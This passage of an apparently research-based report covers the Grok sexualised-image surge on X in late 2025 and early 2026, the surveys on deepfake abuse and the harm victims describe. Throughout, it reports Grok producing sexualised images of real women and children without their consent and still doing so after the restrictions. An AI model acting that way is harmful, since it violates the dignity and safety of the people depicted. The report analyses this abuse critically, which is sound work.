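| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 – January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in Engadget | 11 days from December 29 | Sexualised images of anyone, including all swimwear | 65% | About 3 million |
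| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None given |

The estimates differ mainly over whether a bikini is enough to make an image count as sexual. The Center counted everyone in swimwear, whereas the Times used an AI model to classify images as sexual or not, so it may or may not have counted a plain beach photograph. The Times also left out men. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81 percent of the people in minimal attire and so appeared dressed that way in about 43 percent of all images, close to the Times' 41 percent.

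Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the others. If 6,700 images an hour were 85 percent of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, but the Times' total works out to an average of more than 20,000 an hour. Either Oh chose a quiet day or the collection missed many images.

A count limited to nudity would be much lower than any of these, because the public account mostly produced bikinis, underwear and transparent clothing. But it would leave out a good deal of abuse. A stranger who edits a woman's photograph to put her in a bikini and posts it under her original has sexualised her without her consent. The Center would also have counted a picture of an invented swimmer, which sexualises no real person, because it did not look at what users had asked for. Nor did it say how many of the pictures lacked the consent of the people in them, as the AFP report on SpaceDaily points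 out. The totals of 1.8 million and three million are therefore good evidence of a very large number of sexualised pictures, but they are not counts of synthetic intimate images.

### What the restrictions changed

On January 9, or January 8 according to the companies, X limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 percent of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. If these users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total number of images would have fallen by 78 percent.

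The companies told the Privacy Commissioner that they had also begun blocking requests to sexualise identifiable people that day. AI Forensics also found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. This fits the companies' account, because a fee alone would not obviously change what kind of picture people ask for. Since the fee and the block began together, nobody can say how much of the fall in volume the fee caused.

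On January 14, X announced that nobody could use the public account to put real people in revealing clothing. The companies say they extended the block to Grok's website and app the same day. But Conger and colleagues reported a week later that both still let users make sexual content privately, and AI Forensics found that on January 20 Grok could still sexualise pictures of people.

People also kept making requests in public. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. It found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and April 1, 2026, most of them from late December to January 11, with over 33,000 in February and over 15,000 in March. The search probably missed most requests, because it found only about 380,000 from November through January, while the Times estimated 1.8 million images in nine days. But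 interest was probably fading, since the same search found less than half as many requests in March as in February.

### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues found that Grok was still fulfilling these requests, although the Institute thought it had stopped. From February 19 to March 27, they used ten accounts to visit the public list of Grok's replies at random times and gathered about two million conversations. Grok had generated images in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041.

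An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had apparently asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041 conversations. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94 percent. The published range of 2.94 to 3.05 percent therefore accounts for possible consent but not for errors in finding the images.

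To test the model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations themselves, 100 that it had flagged and 100 that it had not. They agreed fairly well, but sometimes could not tell whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person. The model raised many false alarms, which the later manual check removed, and missed very few cases. But it left more than 47,000 conversations unflagged, and if it missed a case in one in a hundred of them, there would be about 470 more cases and the true rate would be 4 percent. Some of the missing pictures may also have been abusive ones that X had already deleted.

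About 81 percent of the people depicted appeared to be women or girls. The model classed 25.1 percent of all those depicted as content creators, 23.9 percent as celebrities, 22.7 percent as private individuals and 5.3 percent as politicians. A manual check found that its gender labels were almost always right but its public-role labels were right only 52 percent of the time, so the study is a poor guide to how many targets were private people. No single celebrity dominated, since the two most frequent names appeared in only 28 conversations each.

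Only 5.2 percent of the confirmed cases involved a request for swimwear, which had been the trend in January. Users more often asked Grok to make the person's clothes more revealing or replace them with a different sexualised outfit. The filter may have caught swimwear requests more reliably because X's new rule singled out bikinis, or the trend may have passed.

The 3 percent cannot be compared directly with January's 41 to 65 percent, because Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if someone had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person, while the January teams judged the pictures alone. Fontana and colleagues also began after both restrictions, so they have no earlier rate of their own to compare.

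Evidence from later in the year is less precise. X told the Privacy Commissioner in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but the Commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had halved. In June, researchers told Wired that undressing images on X seemed to have become less common, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Wired still found dozens of sexual fakes of famous women through public links to Grok's website. Those links cover only what users chose to share, so they don't show how much people were making in private.

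### Low cost, publicity and an audience

The timing suggests that ease alone doesn't explain the surge. Users had been able to edit strangers' pictures in public since about April 2025, but the surge came eight months later. The new one-click editing button may have contributed, since Red Hot Cyber dates the boom to December 29, when Musk announced it. However, Grok made only a fourteenth as many images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture as in the nine days after it, even though the button was available for most of the earlier period.

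Publicity is a more likely trigger. Musk showed a huge audience what Grok would do, and the press then told many more people, even in articles that condemned it. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's monitoring, news coverage of fake intimate images rose from 3,307 posts in December to 18,510 in January.

Users also copied one another. The trend began with pictures of famous people and soon spread to others, according to PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026). The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* covers 1,641 requests from one hour on January 7, more than half of which used similar or repeated wording. Short requests for the same edit would look alike anyway, so threads in which one user built on another's picture are better evidence of copying. In one case described by The Star, a stranger removed a 23-year-old student's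 boyfriend from a photograph and put her in a bikini, and a second stranger then asked Grok for something more revealing. In its *Follow-Up*, Copyleaks reported the same kind of escalation in other threads and thought that users were collaborating and competing.

People had an added reason to make fakes with Grok because, unlike a private app, it gave them an audience. Someone who wanted to humiliate a woman could do it under her own post while others watched. CIR found that requests about men were often meant to ridicule them, for example by making them look "gross" or dressing them in humiliating outfits. Grok also made fakes easier to produce, and it is impossible to tell from the counts how much was due to that and how much to the audience.

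X's culture may also have mattered. Musk marketed Grok as more irreverent than its rivals. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform's problem with AI-generated sexual images goes well beyond Grok, and 404 Media similarly calls the episode an escalation of how things have always been on X and almost everywhere else online. ChatGPT did not produce sexualized images on a comparable scale, but it had stronger safeguards and did not post its pictures under other people's photographs, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of culture.

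Ease and low price still mattered. Making 1.8 million fakes by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken 300,000 hours, or about 4,200 skilled editors working eight hours a day for nine days. Nudification sites charged an average of 31 cents an image in 2024, so the same number would have cost $558,000 there. A celebrity could have started the same fashion in the Photoshop years, but few of the people who wanted to join in would have had the skill or patience. Most plausibly, publicity and the audience made many more people want to create these images, and nearly all of them could already do so with Grok.

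The episode is much weaker evidence of how many people would make a fake in private if it were free. Some people who joined in on X might never have opened a nudification app, while others may have used one for years and switched to Grok because it was free.

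## How many people have been targeted, and who they are

Counts of images and website visits cannot show how many people have been targeted. Researchers have to survey people to find out, and few have done so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI to make non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence remain limited.

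In surveys of adults, 2 to 7 percent say they have been targeted with a sexual deepfake. About 2 to 3 percent admit to making, sharing or threatening to share one. These rates are so low that a few careless answers can distort them, and the researchers all asked different questions.

### A survey from 2019

The closest thing to a baseline for manual editing is a 2019 online survey of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. In *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, Powell, Scott and colleagues report that 37.7% had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse since the age of 16. DeepNude had barely appeared at the time and face-swap software still took skill, so most of the fakes respondents had in mind were probably manual.

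That figure is only an upper limit for fakes, because it also includes hidden filming, upskirting and the sharing of real private photographs, as well as "digitally altering someone's face or body to create a nude or sexual image". Respondents answered ten yes-or-no items about the content of the image for each of three acts: taking it, distributing it and threatening to distribute it. A long list helps people remember, but answering 30 items also gives them more chances to tick the wrong box.

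Flynn, Powell and others wrote about digitally altered images in the same three countries in 2022. They linked these images with a risk of suffering several kinds of abuse, according to *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026). Adding together the rates for different kinds of abuse would therefore count many victims more than once.

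### Adults who say they have been targeted

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Of these, 2.2% (margin of error 1.8% to 2.6%) said someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them since they turned 18. The rates were highest in Australia (3.7%), South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%). Across all ten countries, 1.8% said they had done one of these things to someone else.

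Only respondents who had reported an altered image were asked whether it was a video, and only those who said yes were asked whether the video was a deepfake. The 2.2% therefore excludes anyone whose photograph was put through a nudification app if the result was a still picture, as well as anyone who was unsure whether a video was a deepfake.

A British survey two years later produced a much higher figure. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes a poll of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, which the consultancy Crest Advisory ran for the police. Jacob Paul of the broadcaster LBC reports that 7% of respondents said someone had used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake.

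There are good reasons to doubt the 7%. Crest Advisory matched its sample to the population by gender, age, ethnicity and region, but told the regulator Ofcom that the survey's design makes it inappropriate to generalise the results. About 100 respondents described themselves as victims. Of these, 51% said they had told the police, 60% had contacted a support service and 61% had contacted the platform. But according to *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), by Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), only 4% of people who reported abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline had also reported it to the police. The helpline deals with real images as well as fakes, and its callers may be unusual, but victims' behaviour alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 51% and 4%. A respondent who rushed through the questionnaire ticking "yes" would be counted as a victim who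 had contacted the police, a support service and the platform.

### What careless answers do to a small rate

Suppose that 1% of the people whom nobody has targeted tick "yes" anyway, out of haste, confusion or mischief. If *p* is the share who answer yes, *t* the true share and *e* the careless share, then

p = t + e(1 − t), so t = (p − e) / (1 − e)

If 2.2% of respondents answer yes (*p*) and careless yes answers make up 1% of all responses (*e*), the true rate is 1.2%. In a sample of 16,693, about 367 people would have answered yes, roughly 165 of them carelessly. Surveying ten times as many people would not help, because there would be ten times as many careless answers. The published margin of error does not account for them, since it covers only the chance variation in who was sampled.

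Surveys are also likely to miss some people who were targeted, because many never find out that someone has made a fake of them and others prefer not to say. If only a share *s* of those targeted know about it and report it, the formula becomes t = (p − e) / (s − e).

| Careless "yes" answers | Targeted people who know and say so | True rate behind a reported 2.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 2.2% |
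| 1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 0% | 50% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 25% | 5.0% |

The two errors can cancel out, but nobody knows whether they do. Under plausible assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to more than twice the published rate.

A careless rate of 1% is probably too high for this survey. The polling company removed bots and people who answered too fast, and a careless respondent would have had to tick "yes" to several questions in a row. Only 0.3% of Belgians reported any perpetration, which could not have happened if 1% of them had ticked that box by mistake. The 2019 survey was more vulnerable to careless answers because it had 30 items. If each item had an independent 1% chance of a mistaken "yes", 26% of people with no experience of abuse would still have reported some. In practice, the same few people tend to make most of the mistakes,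 so the true effect would be smaller.

### Fakes made with AI and without it

Umbach, Henry and three other researchers surveyed 7,231 adults in the UK, Australia and the United States. They asked separately about fakes made with and without AI, which allows the most direct comparison available. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that 3.2% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share an AI fake without consent. Only 1.4% had done so with an image altered without AI, and 0.5% were unsure whether their image involved AI. Döring and Le (2026) also give the 3.2% figure in a guide to research on the subject.

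AI's lead is more striking than the ratio suggests, because respondents reported on their whole adult lives. A 50-year-old has had about 30 years to make a fake with Photoshop and only a few to use a nudification app, yet more than twice as many people admit to using AI. Adding everyone who was unsure to the non-AI group would raise its rate only to 1.9%. Careless answers would not explain the difference either. If 1% of respondents had ticked both boxes without thinking, the corrected rates would be about 2.2% for AI and 0.4% for other methods, which is a larger ratio.

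Survey respondents may have forgotten a picture they edited 20 years ago, or may assume that any recent software uses AI. Some of those who used AI would have made a fake by hand if AI had not been available. The survey is good evidence that AI is now the more common method, but it cannot show how many AI users would otherwise have made no fakes.

Press reports of this survey give rates of 6.1% for the UK, 3.5% for Australia and 2.6% for the United States. Their simple average is 4.1%, but the headline figure is 3.2%. The researchers most likely weighted the countries by population, as Umbach and her co-authors had done in their ten-country survey. The United States has about three-quarters of the three countries' combined population, and weighting by population gives 3.2%. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the American rate, which is less than half the British rate.

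The Crest poll gives a lower figure for making fakes. Of its 1,700 respondents, 79 had made a deepfake of any kind, including jokes and political ones. According to the NPCC, 34% of those 79 had made a sexual deepfake of someone they knew, which is about 27 people, or 1.6% of the sample.

Crest Advisory also found 182 people who had never made a deepfake but said they would. Of these, 51 wanted to make a sexual one of someone they knew, almost twice the number who had done so. If effort holds people back, an easier tool might win over these 51. But the tools were already cheap and simple by April 2025, so something besides price and skill must have been restraining them. Some may have feared the consequences, and others may not have meant their answer.

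### Why the surveys do not show a trend

| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell and colleagues | 2019 | 6,109 people aged 16–64 in three countries | Any image-based sexual abuse, real or fake | 37.7% targeted |
| Umbach and colleagues | 2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Deepfake videos | 2.2% targeted, 1.8% perpetrators |
| Crest poll, in Paul | 2025 | 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales | Sexual or intimate deepfakes | 7% targeted |
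| Later three-country survey, in Hedrih | Published 2026 | 7,231 adults in three countries | AI fakes, photographs or videos | 3.2% perpetrators |

The figures in the last column differ largely because their definitions differ, so they don't reliably show that the abuse nearly vanished by 2023 and then tripled in two years. Even the apparent rise in perpetrators from 1.8% to 3.2% compares videos in ten countries with photographs and videos in three.

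Both surveys that Umbach led included the United States and Australia, which allows a slightly fairer comparison over time. The perpetration rate was 2.6% both times in the United States and rose from 2.4% to 3.5% in Australia. The later survey also covered still pictures, which should have raised both figures even if behaviour had not changed. It used a different company's panel too, and with about 2,400 people per country, chance could account for much of the Australian increase. The steady American figure is evidence against a sharp rise in the number of perpetrators.

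According to the police press release, sexual deepfakes are thought to have increased "in prevalence" by 1,780%, or about nineteenfold, between 2019 and 2024. This figure refers to the amount of content, not the share of people targeted.

### Teenagers

The best before-and-after comparison concerns Australian teenagers. In 2021, before the boom in image models, the Australian Child Maltreatment Study asked respondents whether, before they turned 18, anyone had used the internet or a mobile phone to share sexual images of them without consent. Cubitt and colleagues asked 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 the same question in March and April 2026. The share who said yes was 7.6% in 2021 and 6.4% in 2026.

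The surveys show no apparent increase in image abuse after five years of nudification apps. But the share who said that an adult had solicited them online fell much further, from 17.7% to 11.3%. Adults may have approached fewer children, or the second sample may have reported less of everything, which could hide an increase in image abuse. If the 2026 survey missed over a third of cases, as the fall in solicitation would imply, the comparable figure for shared images would be about 10%. Cubitt and colleagues treat the two surveys as broadly in line, allowing for small differences in sampling. They received 1,894 responses to 39,196 invitations, and those who replied may not be typical.

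Of the teenagers whose images someone had shared, 26% said that AI was involved, which is about 1.7% of all those surveyed. If the figures are right, the share reporting only images that didn't involve AI fell from at most 7.6% to 4.7%, so AI fakes have partly replaced other images instead of adding to them. This would not mean that AI had replaced Photoshop, because most of the other images were probably real photographs.

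The 26% figure is uncertain. It represents about 30 teenagers, and the margin of error gives a range of 17% to 35%. The researchers defined AI so broadly that it included chatbots and the writing aid Grammarly, so a "yes" could mean that someone used AI only to write the accompanying message. But they counted unsure respondents as "no". They also asked only about sharing, so the figures exclude cases where a boy nudifies a classmate's photograph and keeps it on his phone.

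In Cubitt and colleagues' data, about 1.9% of all teenage boys and 1.5% of all teenage girls had an image shared and reported the use of AI, a difference that means little with fewer than 20 cases in each group. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI abuse disproportionately targeted boys, but they base this on only the teenagers whose images someone had shared. Among those teenagers, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls reported the use of AI, but girls were more likely to have had an image shared.

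The survey gives only a rough idea of how many teenagers make fakes. The 8.8% who had used AI to modify an image of someone else include teenagers who made harmless edits, and the 1.7% who had generated pornographic content may have made pictures of invented people. Victims tended to know one another. Among teenagers with a friend who had experienced abuse involving AI, 29.6% had experienced it too. This pattern could come from one perpetrator targeting a group of friends, as we would expect if the low cost of making fakes changes the problem, or from friends using the same risky platforms.

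Child-protection organisations mostly count images, and their totals can include both real children and children who do not exist. Thorn, an American charity that fights child sexual abuse, uses "deepfake nudes" for synthetic pictures of real people and notes that those of minors may be called AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a label that also covers invented children. A survey can count victims whose photographs were altered, such as a pupil whose school picture was used by a classmate. Images of invented children have no such victim to survey, although real children may still have suffered if the model learned from pictures of their abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, also lists revictimisation among the harms in its *AI CSAM Report 2026*, since people can make new images of children whose abuse has already been photographed.

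Grok was used to make an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children, but this figure can't be read as the number of children targeted, because some of the children shown may be invented and a single real child may appear in many images.

### Women and men

Nearly all the evidence researchers have found online suggests that women are the main targets. Crest Advisory cites a 2019 analysis of 14,678 deepfake videos, 96% of which were sexual and showed women, and a 2023 study in which women made up 99% of the people shown in deepfake pornography. Most nudification sites also focus on women, and the confirmed Grok cases from early 2026 fit the same pattern.

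Yet in surveys, men report being targeted more often. In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them. Men were also twice as likely to have received a threat (1.6% against 0.8%). The difference for sharing was small enough to be due to chance. The 2019 survey likewise found that gender did not predict who had experienced image-based sexual abuse overall.

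Umbach and colleagues suggest that sexual extortion explains part of the contradiction. Other research finds that its victims are more often men, and extortionists may never post the pictures where researchers could find them. The famous women in most online videos are also unlikely to answer surveys.

Whether victims find out about the fake probably matters as much. An extortionist has to tell the victim that the picture exists, whereas a man who makes a fake of a colleague for his own use has reason to hide it. Powell and colleagues note that closed online groups appear to trade mainly in images of women and girls, many of whom do not know about them. If women learned about fakes less than half as often as men did, the ten-country figures would be consistent with equal numbers of male and female victims, or with more female ones. Careless survey answers could also distort the comparison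 if men give more of them, which might also help explain why men report more perpetration.

Secrecy cannot explain everything, because some perpetrators say they target men. Among those in the later three-country survey who had shared AI fakes, 56% had shared one of a man and 41% one of a woman, according to Hedrih. The group is small, since only about 300 respondents admitted to any of the acts. The percentages would make sense if many of the pictures were jokes among male friends. The evidence suggests that women are the main targets of fakes made for sexual use, while men make up a larger share of the victims of pranks and blackmail than the pictures online indicate.

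None of the surveys measures harm to the porn performers whose bodies appear in face-swaps. Döring and Le count these performers as a second group of victims and say their views are largely missing from research. A performer is unlikely to notice that someone else's face has been put on her body, so a survey of performers would also miss many cases.

### From celebrities to people the maker knows

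Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual fakes on a 4chan board in early 2026 and found that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. They compare this with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that the practice has shifted from public figures to ordinary people.

A good part of that gap must come from the choice of platform, because much of the earlier research studied MrDeepFakes, which allowed only fakes of celebrities. Users mostly obeyed that rule, so a low share of private people there is not evidence that nobody wanted fakes of them. Measuring the shift properly would require figures from the same 4chan board in an earlier year, which Cui and colleagues did not collect.

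The nearest substitute is the 2020 poll of the Telegram bot's users, most of whom wanted pictures of private individuals. The poll came two years before the release of Stable Diffusion, the model family behind many of the 4chan images. The newer models are therefore very unlikely to have created the demand for private targets, which already existed when people had a tool that needed only one photograph. South Korea's trade in manual fakes of acquaintances suggests that some of this demand predates such tools.

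Errors by the software that sorted the pictures matter less. In a test on 100 images, it correctly distinguished celebrities from other people 88% of the time. Even if every error had labeled a celebrity as a non-celebrity, the share of non-celebrities would still be about 44%, roughly nine times the earlier figure. However, some non-celebrities may be strangers to the maker. Cui and colleagues counted influencers as celebrities only if they had more than 10,000 followers on one platform, so a woman with 8,000 followers whom the maker had never met would be a non-celebrity.

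The 55.8% is also a share of pictures, not of people. Suppose that 1,000 fakes include 558 of private women, each shown once, and 442 spread across 50 celebrities. Private women would then be 558 of the 608 people depicted, or 92%. If the makers instead produced dozens of pictures of the same former girlfriend, that share would fall.

People watch deepfake pornography of different targets from those they make it of. In the ten-country survey, 6.2% of adults had viewed deepfake pornography of a celebrity and 2.9% had viewed some of an ordinary person. Studies of popular public sites will therefore tend to find celebrities, even if most makers target someone else.

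In the later three-country survey, perpetrators most often named current or former sexual partners as their targets. Döring and Le report that in studies of social media posts, the perpetrators were mainly men, and the victims and the people who discovered the fakes were mainly women, often from the perpetrators' social circles. One woman found that her boyfriend was making deepfake pornography of her friends and family. People who post about such discoveries are not a random sample, but their accounts are consistent with the survey.

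### What perpetrators say about their motives

Hedrih reports that people who had made AI fakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who had shared them mostly called it fun or a joke. People who admit to abuse in a survey may prefer such flattering explanations to the truth. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they did it for money.

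Curiosity about the new technology supports the idea that cheap tools lead people to make fakes who would never have made one manually. Someone set on ruining a former partner might have learned to edit photos, or paid someone to make a fake, even in 2005.

A further 0.3% of respondents had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. The bluff works only if the victim believes the person threatening them could have made the images. That used to depend on the person's photo-editing skills, but now almost anyone with a phone could plausibly have made them.

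## What the images do to the people in them

The most detailed evidence on what sexual fakes do to people comes from interviews with 15 victims and 10 perpetrators in Australia. Researchers led by Asher Flynn of Monash University conducted the interviews over Zoom in June 2024. Two papers draw on them, so any agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) mainly reports what happened and why, while *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects.

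A recruitment company found the participants. Victims qualified if someone had made or shared a manipulated sexual image of them without their consent, or had threatened to. The images could be made with AI or by other methods, so the interviews cannot show whether nudification apps hurt people more than Photoshop does. The worst affected people may also have preferred not to take part.

### What victims describe

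Four of the 15 victims had met someone online who then used fakes to demand money. One man, whom the researchers call Lincoln, had refused to undress on a video call, which would have protected him from an extortionist who needed a real picture. The caller instead took a shirtless photograph from his Facebook page, turned it into a sexual picture and, when Lincoln would not pay, sent it to at least one of his friends.

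Other victims knew the person responsible. Stella's former partner sent her pictures of her head on pornographic bodies. He insisted the pictures were of her and said nobody else would know whether they were. She became depressed, drank heavily and came to feel partly to blame. Someone set up a fake OnlyFans account in Taylor's name, using her face on another woman's body. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side hustle.

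Several victims were afraid of pictures they had never seen. Kim, who worked with children in a small community, said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." Ashanti worried about an employer's background checks and about someone finding the picture in 20 years. Flynn and colleagues compare this to continuous traumatic stress, an idea from research on political violence. It describes people who are still in danger, so their vigilance is a reasonable response and not just an after-effect of past events.

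Clare McGlynn and colleagues had described a similar fear in 2021, after interviewing 75 victims, mostly of image-based sexual abuse in general. They wrote of the abuse's "omnipresence", because a picture can resurface at any time. Real images can therefore cause this fear too, but fakes extend it to people who have never taken a nude photograph and used to have good reason to think that none could surface.

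Many of the Australian victims withdrew from other people. Kim gave up social media and group chats and felt anxious in rooms with other people. Paige, who had been single for a long time, said she now wondered why a partner would want a photograph of her. Stella stopped posting pictures and sent them only to close friends and family.

Victoria Rousay studied 58 survivors of sexual deepfakes for a Harvard thesis, and all of them had removed or censored their presence online, according to George (2024) in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*. Such a unanimous result suggests that the people who came forward had been badly affected, so it is a poor guide to what the average victim does. George also reports that some women have left school or a job because of deepfakes.

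People in public life have more to lose by withdrawing. In April 2018, WhatsApp and Twitter users shared a deepfake pornographic video of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub tens of thousands of times. She had been campaigning for justice over the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl. Strangers asked what she charged for sex, and she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. She later said she had "self-censored quite a bit out of necessity." Diane Rwigara believed that Photoshopped nudes of her were also meant to silence her, so fakes can be used this way without AI.

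Victims often doubted that what had happened to them counted as abuse. Some compared it with physical violence and decided it was less serious. McGlynn and Toparlak add that the phrase "deepfake porn" makes it harder for victims to name and understand their experience. Three of the Australian victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action. One officer told Talia to delete the photograph, and Kim was advised to change her phone number.

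### How common the effects are

The interviews show how victims can be harmed, but not how often. The best figures come from *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), which uses data from the ten-country survey of 2023. Of the 3,189 victims asked about their most significant experience of image-based sexual abuse, 61.4% reported at least one harm. The most common was damage to mental health, reported by 33.4%. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report it, and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways.

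These percentages cover secret filming, stolen pictures, threats and the sharing of real photographs as well as fakes. Digitally altered pictures were the least common of the five types of abuse in the survey. Umbach and colleagues do not give separate harm figures for altered pictures, so the survey does not show that a third of people in fakes suffer damage to their mental health.

Many victims said the abuse had not affected them much. The list of harms had no option for "no impact", so people wrote it in under "other". Of the 274 written answers the researchers classified, 74% reported no impact. One Dutch woman was untroubled because the man had kept the footage to himself. Men were more likely than women to say they were fine with it, or found it funny or flattering. However, 30.9% of victims had neither told anyone nor reported the abuse, so friends, police and support services will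 underestimate how many people have been affected.

Articles about deepfakes often repeat percentages of victims said to have considered suicide without a clear source, and these figures call for particular caution. Interview studies do report suicidal thoughts among victims of image-based sexual abuse, so the danger is real. But a percentage means little unless readers can check in the original survey who took part, how they were recruited and whether their pictures were fake. People who contact a charity for help, for example, are likely to be in greater distress than other victims. Small samples are also a problem. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 22 people, 71% of one group of victims, reported high levels of stress and anxiety.

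### Fakes and real photographs

In Henry and colleagues' study, people with altered pictures described much the same harms as people with real ones. The evidence is limited, but it does not show that fakes hurt less than real photographs, even though they reveal nothing private.

Flynn and colleagues conclude that fakes cause harms that other image-based sexual abuse does not. The clearest example is the burden of proving that a picture is fake. Stella did not want to explain to a male police officer that the body was not hers, and could not see how the police could confirm it. Zara expected it to come down to her word against the perpetrator's.

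The harm from a fake image differs from that of a leaked real photograph, but it is not necessarily greater. The victim of a real leak has no falsehood to disprove, but something private has been exposed and she cannot honestly deny that the picture shows her. Flynn and colleagues did not interview a comparison group of people whose real pictures were leaked, so they cannot say which group suffers more overall.

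In three studies for *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Kugler and Pace asked members of the American public how they judged the harm of deepfakes. Based on the harms participants perceived, they argue that courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes the same way as bans on sharing real intimate pictures. Participants may be wrong about how victims feel, but their opinions still matter because victims have to live and work among people who hold them.

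In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2026) showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one nude picture each. A graphic designer had made the pictures with AI and Photoshop, so none showed a real person. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from social media, used an app to make the person appear nude and posted the result. Participants then rated the harm to the victim from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

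| Group | Harm from making the image | Harm from sharing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female victims | 4.17 | 4.22 |
| Male victims | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Women's ratings | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Men's ratings | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| American ratings | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| British ratings | 4.17 | 4.23 |
| Australian ratings | 4.19 | 4.22 |

The differences between groups are statistically reliable but small, and every group rated the harm at about 4. American participants saw less harm in making a fake of a Black woman (3.78) than of an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). Participants in Britain and Australia didn't make this distinction. Eaton and colleagues think some of them may have guessed that the study was about race and adjusted their answers.

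Participants rated making the picture almost as harmful as sharing it. Their ratings are weak evidence about fakes that stay private, because they had all been told the picture was already on social media. In the British studies Dunn describes, participants saw less harm when the maker kept the fake to himself.

### Manual fakes and AI fakes

Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI fake hurts more than a manual one. Eaton and colleagues told all their participants that an app had made the picture, so they could not compare it with one made in Photoshop. They also asked how realistic each picture looked, and taking the answers into account did not change their main results. This shows that realism does not explain the differences between, say, male and female victims, but a crude fake could still do less harm than a convincing one.

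Flynn and colleagues list several features that set sexual deepfakes apart from other image-based abuse. Most of those that affect what a single picture does to someone are older than AI:

| Feature of sexual deepfakes | Does it apply to manual fakes? |
| --- | --- |
| No real intimate picture has to exist | Yes |
| The victim may have to prove that the picture is false | Yes, if it is convincing |
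| The picture closely resembles the victim | Yes, if the maker is skilled |
| Almost anyone can make one quickly and cheaply | No |
| One person can make and spread a large number | Only slowly |

Stella and Taylor both described a composite of their own face and another woman's body, a kind of image that fakers were making in the 1990s. Their accounts would apply equally to images made without AI. Taylor's manager would presumably have made the same mistake if he had seen an equally good Photoshop composite.

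AI could still make the average fake more harmful, since most manual fakes were too poor to pass for real photographs. It also gives victims more reason to fear that the abuse will continue after a website removes the first picture. But some AI pictures are obviously fake, and a skilled editor can make more realistic ones by hand, so the method alone doesn't determine how realistic a picture is.

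An experiment could separate the effect of how a fake was made from the effect of how real it looks. Researchers would show two groups the same picture, telling one that it came from an app and the other that someone edited it by hand. Two more groups would get the same explanations with a cruder version. This would measure only what observers think, so researchers would also need to ask victims how the fake was made, how real it looked and who saw it. If they didn't ask who saw it, AI fakes could appear more harmful only because more people had seen them.

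A perpetrator whom Flynn and colleagues call Idris said that malicious, realistic pictures caused harm, but crude fakes that were clearly a joke did not. He had an obvious reason to think so, because he had made a fake of a friend whom others were teasing for "acting a bit gay". Another man, Luca, printed fakes of his friends on T-shirts. Probably nobody believed those pictures were real, but a picture can humiliate someone without fooling anybody. The researchers did not interview the men in the pictures, so some may really have found them funny.

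### Will people stop caring once anything can be faked?

Some people expect fakes to lose their power as the public gets used to them. The fullest version of this argument comes from Marco Viola and Cristina Voto, who were working at universities in Rome and Turin when they published what they called an optimistic "counter-prophecy". Viola and Voto (2021), in *La diffusione non consensuale di contenuti intimi ai tempi dei deepfake*, argue roughly as follows:

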